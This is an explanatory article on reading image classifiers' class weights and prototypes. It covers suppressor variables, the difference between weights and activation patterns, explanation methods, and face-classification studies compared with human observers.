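# Reading what an image classifier has learned about each class from its weights and prototypes

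## Class weights, prototypes and weight images

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat", "truck" or "the digit 7". Developers train it on labelled pictures, using a procedure that adjusts the classifier's numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. In the simplest designs, the trained classifier has one list of numbers per class, with one number for each value in an input picture, so anyone can display the list as a picture. Sometimes this picture shows what the classifier has learned about the class, and sometimes it looks like coloured static.

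A class weight is a vector that the classifier uses to score the input. The classifier multiplies it with the picture, value by value, and adds up the results. A prototype is a stored point that the classifier compares with the input by distance or similarity. With the most common distance, prototypes lead to the same kind of score as class weights.

Research in this field often uses four collections of labelled images. MNIST contains small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes that include ships, horses and cars. ImageNet is far larger, with more than 14 million images in 22,000 classes according to *Distance-Based Image Classification* (Mensink, Verbeek and colleagues, 2013). The 2010 competition built on ImageNet used 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. CUB-200 has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species,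 many of them hard to tell apart.

### Linear scores on pixels

To a computer a grey picture is a grid of brightness values, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255, and a colour picture is three such grids, for red, green and blue. Writing all the values one after another turns the picture into a vector $x$. A CIFAR-10 image gives $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ values. For each class $k$ a linear classifier stores a class weight $w_k$ of the same length and a single number $b_k$, the bias, and computes

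$$s_k = w_k \cdot x + b_k.$$

The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. With ten classes, the class weights form the rows of a 10 × 3,072 matrix.

Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, teach the arithmetic with a picture of only four pixels. The weights are invented, but the sums work as they would in a trained classifier. Here are two of the classes:

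| Position | Pixel | Cat weight | Product | Dog weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 56 | 0.2 | 11.2 | 1.5 | 84.0 |
| Top right | 231 | −0.5 | −115.5 | 1.3 | 300.3 |
| Bottom left | 24 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 50.4 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bias | | | 1.1 | | 3.2 |
| **Score** | | | **−96.8** | | **437.9** |

The dog score is much higher than the cat score. The cat score is low almost entirely because of the bright pixel at top right, where the cat weight is negative. A pixel's contribution depends on both its weight and its brightness, so the largest cat weight, 2.0 at bottom right, adds almost nothing because that pixel is nearly black.

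### Drawing the weights

A class weight has one value per pixel, so reversing the flattening turns it into an image, called a weight image. *Linear Classifiers* (2023), a robotics course lecture from the University of Michigan and the University of Minnesota, describes this as stretching the rows of the matrix into images. The cat row becomes a two-by-two square with 0.2 and −0.5 on top and 0.1 and 2.0 below.

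A screen cannot show negative brightness, so drawing the square requires a rule for turning weights into shades. A common rule maps the smallest weight of each class to black (0) and the largest to white (255). The cat square then has shades of 71 and 0 on top and 61 and 255 below, and the dog square has 182 and 158 on top and 255 and 0 below. Each has one black pixel, which stands for −0.5 in the cat square, where brightness counts against the class, and for zero in the dog square, where brightness has no influence. A viewer who assumes that black means the same thing in both squares will misread one of them.

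The safer rule maps zero to a neutral colour, such as mid-grey, and uses one symmetric range for all classes. Positive weights then look lighter than grey and negative ones darker (or red and blue, on a two-colour scale). However, a few large weights can hide the rest. With a range from −2.1 to 2.1, three of the four cat pixels fall between 97 and 140, close to the neutral 127 or 128, so the square looks like one white pixel on a grey background.

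The colours in a weight image are also ambiguous. Each position in a colour picture has three weights, which set its red, green and blue values in the weight image. A patch may look red because red light there raises the score, or because green and blue light lower it.

A single weight image is partly arbitrary, because only the differences between class weights determine the classifier's answer. Adding the same vector to every class weight changes every weight image, but it shifts all the scores for an input by the same amount, so no decision changes. A weight image can also depend on how the data were prepared. *CS231n_Notes_1.2*, a set of notes on Stanford's computer vision course, recommends subtracting the average training image from every input. For a given class weight, this changes only the corresponding bias. But if the developer also rescales each pixel position by its own factor,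 the same classifier has two different weight images for each class, one in the rescaled units and one in the original units.

Turning an image into a vector throws away its spatial structure, as a computer vision lecture at UBC points out, and drawing the weights as an image puts that layout back. If someone shuffled the pixels of every training image in the same way, a linear classifier could reach exactly the same scores with its weights shuffled to match. The formula for $s_k$ doesn't require neighbouring pixels to have similar weights, and it doesn't favour outlines or smooth surfaces.

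### Template matching and the two-headed horse

Weight images are usually described as templates. Krishna (2026), in *Image Classification*, labels the cat row of the four-pixel example "Cat template", and *CS231n_Notes_1.2* describes the classifier as comparing the input with one learned template per class and picking the best fit. On CIFAR-10 the templates are crude, but a person can partly interpret them. The car template is red, which, according to the notes, hints that the training set has more red cars than cars of any other colour. The horse template seems to have two heads, one at each end, because some horses in the photographs face left and others right.

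The two-headed horse follows from the form of the score. Take a horse facing left, $x_L$, and a horse facing right, $x_R$, and lay one over the other at half strength. For any class weight,

$$w \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}(x_L + x_R) + b = \tfrac{1}{2}(w \cdot x_L + b) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w \cdot x_R + b).$$

The overlay's "horse" score is the average of the two horses' scores, and its margin over any other class is the average of their margins. So a linear classifier that recognises both horses must also classify the overlay as a horse, however it was trained. More data does not help, because the classifier has only one vector for each class. The University of Michigan and University of Minnesota lecture gives the example of mustard bottles, which can lie at any angle on a table, so one template cannot hold all the angles separately.

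The word "template" is somewhat misleading, because the score doesn't strictly measure resemblance. Halving a picture's brightness halves the dot product, though a person sees the same object in dimmer light. The weight image shows the direction in which the score rises fastest, but the highest-scoring picture is not a copy of it. In the four-pixel example, the picture with the highest cat score has every pixel with a positive cat weight at 255 and the one with a negative weight at 0, so a pixel with a weight of 0.1 is as white as one with a weight of 2.0.

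### From prototypes to linear scores

A nearest-prototype classifier stores a point $c_k$ for each class and gives the input the label of the closest point. In *Prototype-based Neural Network Layers*, Saralajew, Rees and colleagues (2018) survey the methods that grew out of this rule. One is learning vector quantization, developed by Kohonen in 1988, which moves labelled prototypes during training to improve classification. The simplest choice of $c_k$ is the pixel-by-pixel mean of the training images of class $k$, which needs no such procedure and is itself an image.

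Suppose the classifier uses squared Euclidean distance, the sum of the squared differences between the pixels of $x$ and those of $c_k$. The closest prototype is the one with the largest value of $-\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - c_k\|^2$, and multiplying this out gives

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - c_k\|^2 = c_k \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\|c_k\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2.$$

The last term is the same for every class, so it does not affect which class has the highest score. Dropping it leaves a linear score with $w_k = c_k$ and $b_k = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|c_k\|^2$. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, do the same expansion without the factor of one half and get $w_k = 2c_k$ and $b_k = -c_k \cdot c_k$, which ranks the classes identically.

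A dot product alone favours bright prototypes, and the bias removes exactly that advantage. Consider two-by-two pictures with pixel values from 0 to 1, listed row by row. Class A has a bright left column as its prototype, $(1, 0, 1, 0)$, and class B has a bright top row, $(1, 1, 0, 0)$. The input is a slightly smudged left column, $(0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1)$. Its squared distance is 0.15 to A and 1.15 to B. The linear scores are $1.6 - 1 = 0.6$ for A and $1.1 - 1 = 0.1$ for B, so both methods choose A, and the scores differ by half the difference between the squared distances, as expected. If a third class C has a plain white prototype, $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, its dot product with the input is 1.9, the highest of the three, but its bias of −2 lowers its score to −0.1, below both A and B.

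The discarded term is useful because it gives the distance a fixed minimum of zero, which means a perfect match. Saralajew and colleagues note that this minimum makes prototype methods attractive for spotting outliers, inputs that resemble no class. A linear score has no such minimum, and a high score may just mean that the picture is bright.

So the two families share the form of their score and differ in how training sets the vectors. A prototype fixes its own bias, while an ordinary linear classifier has a free one. Mensink and colleagues show that lifting the restrictions on $w_k$ and $b_k$ turns the nearest-class-mean rule into standard logistic regression, a linear classifier trained to give the correct labels high probability. The converse step, from trained weights back to prototypes, belongs with the handwritten digits. (One weight vector per class can always satisfy the same formula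 for the score and still look nothing like a class mean.)

The accuracy gained by fitting class weights instead of using class means depends on the space in which the images are represented. In *Visual Classification 1*, Brown compares the two methods on CIFAR-10 pixels, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. Class means reach 27% accuracy, while weights fitted by least squares to give a score near 1 for the right class and near 0 for the others reach 35%. Brown also draws the fitted templates under different amounts of regularisation, a penalty on large weights, with captions ranging from overfitting to possible oversmoothing. The person training the classifier chooses the penalty, and that choice changes how the templates look.

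Mensink and colleagues found a much smaller gap on ImageNet, using computed features instead of pixels. They trained a projection of those features to 128 dimensions and represented each class by its mean in the projected space. The error rate was 39.0%, compared with 38.2% for linear classifiers trained separately for each class on the same features. The sizes of the gaps are not comparable because the data and the measure differ from Brown's, but it is plausible that class means work better when training can change the space in which they are computed. Snell and colleagues suggest something similar for neural networks, that the network computing the features can learn all the non-linearity the task needs, so a linear rule is enough at the end.

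Pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two images look. Li and colleagues show a portrait beside three altered copies, one with parts covered, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted. All three are the same pixel distance from the original, though a person would hardly notice the shift. This is why most modern classifiers compare images in a feature space, the space of vectors that a network computes from images before its final layer. The final layer, called the linear readout, applies the same formula to features instead of $x$. Class weights and prototypes in feature space don't have one value per pixel, so drawing either one as an image requires another method.

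Storing several prototypes per class can avoid the two-headed horse. Mensink and colleagues group the images of each class into clusters and use the centre of each cluster as a prototype. With one centre per class, this is the class mean, and with as many centres as images, it becomes a weighted comparison with every training example. If the horse class has one centre for left-facing horses and another for right-facing ones, it no longer has a single linear score, so the averaging argument does not apply and an overlay of the two horses need not be classified as a horse.

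### Three questions about a picture

People may look at a weight image or a prototype to learn what the class looks like, what the classifier responds to, or how the classifier will label the next image. These questions are easy to confuse, and a picture that helps with one can be useless for the others.

A class mean in pixel space is a blurry picture of what the photographs in that class look like on average. It depends only on the photographs, so it is the same whether or not anyone uses it to classify images.

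We can test what a classifier responds to by changing the input and seeing whether the score moves. For a linear classifier on pixels, the weight image gives a complete answer, because raising one pixel by one unit changes $s_k$ by exactly the weight at that pixel, whatever the rest of the picture contains. But the weights also depend on the other classes. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2022) observe in *Distance Based Image Classification* that most classifiers rely on boundaries that separate a class from everything else. Four legs are visible in most photographs of horses, but they do little to separate horses from deer. *CS231n_Notes_1.2* suggests that a ship classifier might well give positive weight to blue at the sides of the picture, which is not part of a ship but often means water. A weight vector works as a filter that extracts a signal and cancels what interferes with it, so it need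 not resemble the activation pattern, which shows how the pixels vary with that signal.

The weight images and biases of all ten CIFAR-10 classes together determine every decision of the classifier, but nobody can add up 3,072 products by eye, so viewers get only a rough idea of what it will do. From the red car template, for example, a viewer might guess that a green car will get a lower score than a red one of the same shape, and that guess can be checked. Finding out whether such guesses are right often enough to be useful requires an experiment in which one group sees the weight images and then predicts the classifier's answers on new images, while another group makes the same predictions without the weight images.

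## Why a linear classifier's weight image does not look like its class

The idea that a class weight is a filter comes from brain imaging, where researchers train linear classifiers on signals from scalp electrodes to tell, for example, whether a person is imagining a movement of the left or the right hand. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed that a map of these weights on the head can be misleading about where the brain handles the movement. An electrode that picks up nothing about the task can get a large weight, and one that picks up the task signal well can get a small weight. The argument uses only linear algebra, so it holds for pixels as well as electrodes.

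### Two pixels and a lamp

Suppose a camera with two pixels watches a small lamp, and a classifier has to tell whether the lamp is on. The left pixel shows the lamp, the right pixel shows the wall next to it, and daylight falls on both. Let $s$ be the signal from the lamp (1 for on, −1 for off) and $d$ the daylight, measured from its average. The two pixel values are

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

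The daylight is a distractor. If it varies independently of the lamp, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 2, a classifier that uses only the left pixel is right about 69% of the time, and one that uses only the right pixel does no better than chance. But because $x_1 - x_2 = s$, a classifier with weights $(1, -1)$ is always right.

The weight image has one light pixel and one dark pixel, equally strong. The wall's brightness is unrelated to the lamp, though a viewer might conclude from the image that the wall is darker when the lamp is on. The right pixel is a suppressor variable, an input that is statistically unrelated to the class but improves the prediction because the classifier can use it to cancel noise in another input.

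To find out where the signal is, Haufe and colleagues compute how each pixel varies with the classifier's output. The covariances of the pixels with one another form a matrix $\mathrm{Cov}(x)$, and the covariance of every pixel with the output $w \cdot x$ is $\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,w$. In the lamp example the signal has variance 1 and the daylight has variance 4, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,w = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

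This is the activation pattern. It has a bright left pixel and a neutral right one, as it should. It stays proportional to $(1, 0)$ whatever the variances of the lamp and the daylight.

Haufe and colleagues distinguish backward models, which compute the signal from the data, from forward models, which describe how the data arise from the signal. A linear classifier is a backward model because it computes its output $\hat{s} = w \cdot x$ from the pixels $x$. The corresponding forward model is $x = a\hat{s} + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the part of the picture that is uncorrelated with the output. They prove that each $w$ has exactly one matching $a$, which is $\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,w$ divided by the variance of the output. Each entry of $a$ is the slope from regressing one pixel on the output, so it gives the average change in that pixel when the output rises by one unit. $w$ and $a$ have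 the same direction if the pixels are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Photographs are far from meeting this condition because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

The signal can have little effect on the weights. In *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) point out that in a two-dimensional example like this one, the distractor alone fixes the direction of the weight vector. If daylight fell twice as strongly on the wall as on the lamp, the weights would have to change to $(1, -\tfrac{1}{2})$ to cancel it. If instead the lamp lit the wall at half strength, the weights would become $(2, -2)$, which is the old weight image with more contrast.

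### The general case

Linear discriminant analysis is a classical way to fit a linear classifier, and its weights have an exact formula. It assumes that the pictures of each class follow a normal distribution around the class mean, $\mu_1$ or $\mu_0$, and that both classes have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. If the two classes are equally common, the best answer is the class with the higher probability density at $x$. The logarithm of the ratio of the densities is

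$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu_1)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_0) = (\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma^{-1}x + \text{constant},$$

because the terms that are quadratic in $x$ cancel. So the classifier is linear, with

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

Multiplying the weight vector $w$ by $\Sigma$ gives the activation pattern, $\Sigma w = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, which is the difference of the class means. Using the covariance of all the pictures together, instead of the covariance within a class, changes only the length of this vector. Anything in the weight image that is not in the difference of the means comes from $\Sigma^{-1}$. If $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the weight vector points along the difference of the means, and the classifier is the nearest-class-mean rule.

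Haufe and colleagues give an example with two inputs whose noise is negatively correlated. The class means are $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$, so only the first input differs between the classes. The best weights are proportional to $(1, 2)$, which gives the uninformative input twice the weight of the informative one, with the same sign. A viewer therefore cannot pick out suppressors by looking for small or negative weights. Using both inputs raises the correlation with the class label from 0.83 to 0.92.

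They also simulated 64 inputs on an 8 × 8 grid, like a small picture. The signal was in the two left-hand corners, and a stronger distractor was in the two top corners. Over 100 simulated data sets, the weights of ordinary logistic regression had an average correlation of only 0.44 with the true signal pattern, while the activation patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99. The classifiers also consistently put large weights on the top right corner, which had no signal. Those weights would have passed a significance test for being different from zero, so a weight that is stable across data sets is not evidence of a signal at that location.

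### Why the weights look grainy on photographs

Weight images learned from photographs often look like static because of how photographs vary. Any picture is a sum of waves, and the frequency $f$ of a wave is the number of cycles it completes across the picture. A wave with 2 cycles looks like broad shading, and one with 32 looks like fine stripes. In typical photographs, the power of the waves (their average squared strength) falls roughly as $1/f^2$.

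To use this fact we need to assume that the statistics are stationary, meaning that the covariance of two pixels depends only on the offset between them and not on where in the picture they are. Apart from effects at the edges, the waves are then the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, and each eigenvalue is the power $P(f)$ of its wave. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ divides every wave by its power. If $\Delta(f)$ is the strength of a wave in the difference of the class means, its strength in the weight image is

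$$w(f) = \frac{\Delta(f)}{P(f)} \propto f^2\,\Delta(f).$$

From 2 to 32 cycles, $f^2$ grows by a factor of $(32/2)^2 = 256$. Suppose the difference of the means contains a 32-cycle wave that is 100 times weaker than the 2-cycle wave. It would be too faint to notice there, but in the weight image it is 2.56 times stronger than the 2-cycle wave. A CIFAR-10 picture is too small to hold more than 16 cycles, so the largest boost relative to 2 cycles is 64.

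This boost improves accuracy. Large areas of light and dark vary a lot between photographs for reasons unrelated to the class, like the daylight in the lamp example. Fine detail varies much less, so a small but consistent difference in it can be better evidence of the class than a large difference in shading.

The boost also magnifies random errors in the class means, which are estimated from a limited number of pictures. These errors have the same spectrum as the photographs, with an amplitude that falls as $1/f$. Multiplying by $f^2$ makes their amplitude grow in proportion to $f$, so they are 16 times stronger at 32 cycles than at 2. The weight image will therefore contain fine-grained noise even if two classes do not differ in fine detail. More training pictures reduce this noise, but not the grain that reflects real differences between the classes.

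Photographs are only roughly stationary, because the sky is usually at the top, photographers tend to centre their subjects, and aligned portraits always have the eyes in the same place. The factor of 256 is therefore an idealisation. But neighbouring pixels are still strongly correlated, so an accurate classifier gains from subtracting them from each other. Haufe and colleagues found a similar effect in real recordings from 59 scalp electrodes, where the skull blurs the signals. Filters that extracted a brain rhythm changed sharply from one electrode to the next, while the matching patterns were smooth. A single source in the brain explained each pattern almost perfectly (correlations of 0.96 to 0.98) but explained the filters poorly (0.27 to 0.56).

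A ridge penalty, which adds a multiple $\lambda$ of the squared length of $w$ to the training loss, tames the boost. The weights become

$$w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

so the classifier divides each wave by $P(f) + \lambda$ instead of $P(f)$. This hardly affects waves whose power is well above $\lambda$. For waves whose power is well below it, the boost levels off at $1/\lambda$.

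| Size of the penalty λ | Boost at 32 cycles relative to 2 cycles |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 256 |
| Equal to the power at 32 cycles | 128.5 |
| Equal to the power at 8 cycles | 16 |
| Equal to the power at 2 cycles | 2.0 |
| Very large | 1 |

With a very large penalty, the weight image is simply a faint copy of the difference of the class means. This would explain why Brown's CIFAR-10 templates go from noisy to very smooth as the penalty grows. (Adversarial training also changes linear weights, in a way that a later section works out.)

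A smoother weight image is still a filter, though. In the lamp example, a ridge penalty equal to the variance of the daylight leaves the wall pixel with half the weight of the lamp pixel and the opposite sign. In the 64-input simulation, two kinds of penalty raised the correlation between the weights and the signal from 0.44 to 0.65 and 0.76, still well below the correlation for the activation patterns. Haufe and colleagues warn in particular against penalties that set most weights to zero, because a filter with few non-zero weights can extract a signal present in many inputs.

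### Suppressors in other explanation methods

There are many other methods for showing which inputs matter to a classifier. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out by formula what a range of them give for a problem with two inputs. The first input contains the class label plus noise, and the second contains only noise that correlates with the noise in the first. If the correlation is $c$ and the noise has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the best classifier has

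$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the ratio is −1.01, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the informative input's.

Most of the popular methods gave the suppressor some importance, including LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one input), the standard version of SHAP (which divides the score among the inputs by a rule from game theory), and counterfactual explanations (which are based on the smallest change to the input that would change the classifier's answer). The activation pattern gave it exactly zero, as did a few other methods that use the correlations in the data as well as the classifier.

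Whether the popular methods are wrong depends on what "important" means. Wilming and colleagues tentatively define an important input as one that has a statistical association with the class. By this definition, the wall pixel must get zero importance. However, shuffling the wall pixel's values among the pictures would lower the lamp classifier's accuracy from 100% to about 64%, which is worse than using the lamp pixel alone. A method that gives the wall pixel high importance therefore correctly reflects what the classifier uses, but it would be a mistake to infer that the wall contains information about the lamp.

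### From linear classifiers to networks

A deep network is made of many small linear filters. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and in many networks it then replaces negative results with zero. People usually trace a class score back to the pixels by computing the gradient, which passes backwards through the units' weights. If each unit's weights are a filter, the resulting picture has the same problem as a weight image.

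In *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016), Kindermans, Müller and colleagues replaced weights with learned patterns in a small network for handwritten digits with added noise. The resulting heatmaps concentrated on the centre of the picture, where the digits vary, but often marked the black area beside a digit as more important than the digit itself.

The full method, PatternNet, followed in 2017. It works back from the output through the network as a gradient calculation does, but uses each unit's activation pattern in place of its weights. A companion method, PatternAttribution, uses the product of weight and pattern to show how much each pixel contributes to the score. Since a unit behaves differently for positive and negative sums, Kindermans and colleagues estimate a separate pattern for each case.

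They tested this on VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they estimated the signal in its input, subtracted it, and checked how well a linear regression could still recover the unit's output from the remainder. A good estimate should leave little to recover. Using the weights as the direction of the signal worked to some extent in the first layer, but in higher layers it was hardly better than using a random direction. The patterns did much better in every layer. This is fairly strong evidence that weights inside deep networks also largely serve to cancel distractors.

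In a second test, the researchers blanked out small patches of a photograph, starting with those that a heatmap ranked as most important, and measured how fast the network's confidence fell. Confidence fell fastest, by a wide margin, with heatmaps based on two patterns per unit. Heatmaps based on a single linear pattern, as in the original formula, did worse than those based on the weights and beat only a random order. So the formula that works for a linear classifier does not carry over unchanged to a deep network.

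Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, take a different approach called PatternLocal. They approximate the network near one picture with a linear model, for example by using LIME. Then they regress the inputs on that model's output, giving more weight to training pictures that resemble the chosen one. This produces an activation pattern for the data near that picture.

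They illustrate it with three inputs, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where the class depends on whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. No linear classifier can solve this, but the sign of $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$ does. Differentiating the product at any point gives weights that satisfy $w_3 = w_2 - w_1$, so the suppressor $x_3$ usually has a non-zero weight. Its covariance with the local linear output is

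$$\sigma_d^2\,(w_1 - w_2 + w_3) = 0,$$

where $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of $d$. The local pattern therefore gives $x_3$ no importance.

PatternLocal also did well on artificial 64 × 64-pixel images where the class depended on block shapes hidden in noise and the researchers knew which pixels belonged to the shapes. It beat the other explanation methods when the task was non-linear. But when the shapes moved and rotated and the noise was spatially correlated, simple edge detectors, which do not use the classifier, did as well or better. The method also needs images that line up with one another, as brain scans do. Gjølbye and colleagues say it may fail on ordinary photographs, where a given pixel can show anything.

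One way around this is to work in feature space, where inputs are no longer tied to positions in the picture. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained bird classifiers not to rely on whether the background was land or water, which required finding the direction in which the features change when the background changes. One candidate was the weight vector of a linear classifier trained to detect the background, which is a filter. Another was the difference between the mean features for each background, which is the activation pattern of linear discriminant analysis. The difference of means worked better than the trained classifiers they tried. This is a useful practical test because they used the direction to change a network instead of just looking at it.

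### What the activation pattern leaves out

Activation patterns also have a serious weakness, because they don't show which pixels a classifier relies on. Suppose the lamp example has a third pixel that shows the lamp just as the first does, so $x_3 = s + d$. Classifiers with weights $(1, -1, 0)$ and $(0, -1, 1)$ both always output $s$, so they have the same activation pattern, $(1, 0, 1)$. But if someone covers the third pixel with tape, the first classifier still outputs $s$ and the second doesn't.

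Mauri, Cerri and colleagues (2023) show in *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* that a linear model's activation pattern depends on its weights only through its predictions. The pattern can be calculated using only the training pictures and the model's output on each of them, so models with similar outputs have similar patterns even when they use different parts of the picture. The paper demonstrates this with linear models that predict a person's age from a brain scan, trained on 2,600 people. One model could use only a box around the fluid-filled spaces in the middle of the brain, and another only one half of the brain. Both had average errors within 6% of an unrestricted model's, and their activation patterns looked very similar, covering regions that the models never used.

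Linear discriminant analysis is the extreme case, because its activation pattern is the difference of the class means, which does not depend on a classifier. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern adds nothing to an analysis of each input separately. Other classifiers do affect their patterns, but the effect can be hard to interpret. With a heavy ridge penalty, for example, the pattern tends towards a blurred version of the difference of the means.

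Even a classifier with random weights would have a smooth activation pattern, so smoothness does not show that a classifier has learned something sensible. Under the $1/f^2$ rule, multiplying by the covariance weakens waves of 32 cycles by a factor of 256 relative to waves of 2 cycles, which leaves soft, natural-looking blotches. The pattern would be correct, since the classifier's output does vary with the broad shading of photographs, but a viewer could easily mistake it for a blurry object.

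The choice of picture should therefore depend on the question. The weight image predicts the effect of changing a pixel. In the two-pixel lamp example, it correctly implies that painting the wall black would make the classifier report that the lamp is on. The activation pattern shows how pictures with high scores differ on average from pictures with low scores, which is close to how the classes themselves differ if the classifier is accurate. It does not show the effect of changing a pixel. A study of bone scans, *Frame-invariant topological representations of trabecular bone microarchitecture for strength prediction* (2025), gives the same warning about its own patterns, describing them as neither causal effects nor derivatives. Labeling a new picture requires the weights. Using the pattern $(1, 0)$ instead would mean reading the lamp pixel alone, which gives the right label only 69% of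 the time.

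## Faces: linear and prototype classifiers compared with human observers

Aligned portraits suit linear classifiers better than most photographs do, because each pixel shows roughly the same part of the face in every portrait. In *Machine Learning Applied to Perception* (2005), Wichmann, Graf and colleagues trained four linear classifiers on people's judgements of whether the face in a portrait was male or female, and turned each classifier's weights into a picture. To compare the classifiers with people, they added these pictures to a face and measured how much of each picture an observer needed to tell male from female.

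### From 200 faces to four pictures

The researchers used 200 grey-scale portraits, half of them of women, with 256 × 256 = 65,536 pixels each. They first applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of pictures varies most. Each direction is a picture, called an eigenface, and every portrait is the average face plus a weighted sum of eigenfaces. The researchers kept all 200 components, so 200 numbers described each portrait exactly.

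The weight vector of each classifier is a weighted sum of the training faces, and the classifiers differ in how much each face counts. In the class-mean prototype classifier, all faces of a class count equally, so the weight vector is the average male face minus the average female face. A support vector machine chooses the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, so only faces close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it count. A relevance vector machine, a probabilistic method, favours solutions that use very few faces, and these tend to lie far from the boundary. The Fisher discriminant, which is the linear discriminant analysis of the previous section, corrects the difference of the means for covariance and so amplifies fine detail.

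Let $B$ be the matrix with one eigenface per row. A portrait $x$ has the components $e = B(x - \bar{x})$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average face, and the classifier's score is

$$w \cdot e + b = (B^\top w)\cdot(x - \bar{x}) + b.$$

So $W = B^\top w$ has one weight per pixel, with positive weights counting towards male. Wichmann and colleagues call this weight image of the whole system a decision image.

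The eyes and the beard region stood out in the class-mean classifier's decision image. The other three classifiers spread their weights over more of the face. Training the classifiers on people's answers instead of the true genders made all four decision images look slightly more like faces, with more emphasis on the eyes and mouth. Wichmann and colleagues infer that people rely heavily on these regions and that this is a poor strategy, since people got 16% of the faces wrong and three of the classifiers trained on the true genders got at most 1% wrong. This comparison may make the classifiers look better than they are, because a linear classifier with 200 numbers per face can fit almost any labelling of 200 faces.

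In an earlier study, *Insights from Machine Learning Applied to Human Visual Classification*, Graf and Wichmann made a fairer comparison by testing classifiers on faces left out of training. The support and relevance vector machines still made fewer errors than people, while the class-mean classifier made more. But people had learned about gender from faces with hair, beards and glasses, and the researchers had removed such cues from the portraits.

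### Which classifier matches people

Graf and Wichmann also recorded how quickly and how confidently 27 people judged the faces. If a person's decisions resemble those of a linear classifier, faces far from its boundary should be easy. The researchers ranked the faces by their distance from each boundary, and correlated this ranking with people's errors, reaction times and confidence:

| Classifier | Errors | Reaction time | Confidence |
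|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance vector machine | −0.65 | −0.71 | 0.67 |
| Support vector machine | −0.60 | −0.69 | 0.59 |
| Several prototypes per class | −0.39 | −0.45 | 0.40 |
| One class mean per class | −0.29 | −0.35 | 0.24 |

These classifiers used a description of each face's texture and shape. In *Classification of faces in man and machine* (2006), Graf, Wichmann and colleagues used pixels instead and again found that the class-mean classifier was a worse model of human observers than the support vector machine.

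Wichmann and colleagues predicted from the correlations that a genderless face would come to look male or female fastest along the decision images of the support and relevance vector machines. On each trial, four observers, including Wichmann, saw two versions of the genderless face side by side. One version had some amount of a decision image added and the other had the same amount subtracted, and the observers had to tell which looked male and which female. Each block of 256 trials covered four classifiers at eight amounts, with eight repetitions of each combination. The three observers new to the task practised for about 2,000 trials before the five or six blocks that counted.

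To reach the same accuracy, all four observers needed more of the class-mean and Fisher images than of the support vector machine's image, by a factor of 1.2 to nearly 3.0 and about 1.7 on average. The difference was statistically significant for every observer at 90% correct, and in five of eight comparisons at 75% correct. Observers needed nearly equal amounts of the support and relevance vector machines' images.

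We can translate these ratios into angles if we assume the observer is also linear, with a template $t$. Adding an amount $\lambda$ of a decision image of unit length changes the observer's internal score by $\lambda\|t\|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the template. The amount needed for a given change is therefore proportional to $1/\cos\theta$. Even if the support vector machine's image matched the template perfectly, a ratio of 1.7 would put the other image 54° away from it. That angle is large, but a random direction in 200 dimensions would typically need about 14 times as much as a perfect match, so the class means capture a good part of what people use. Wichmann and colleagues acknowledge that some direction they did not test might work even better than the support vector machine's.

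The pictures that looked most like a typical man and woman did not reliably come from the most human-like classifier. Wichmann and colleagues also drew two "generalised portraits" per classifier, by averaging separately the faces with positive and negative weights. For the class-mean classifier these are just the average man and the average woman, and they look clearly male and female. The support vector machine's portraits look androgynous, because it relies on faces near the boundary, yet its decision image was among the two that worked best on people. The relevance vector machine did equally well with clearly male and female portraits, and the Fisher discriminant did badly with androgynous ones. (The researchers did not ask anyone to rate how natural the pictures looked.)

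People may still use prototypes, but ones formed from thousands of faces seen over a lifetime. Graf and Wichmann acknowledge that their argument against prototypes assumes that the average of their 200 faces is close to a person's own average face. In *Estimating predictive stimulus features from psychophysical data* (2010), Macke and Wichmann later fitted logistic regression to people's answers and could predict how likely individual observers were to misclassify particular faces. Again, the direction that best predicted the answers differed from the line between the class means.

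### Estimating a person's template from noise

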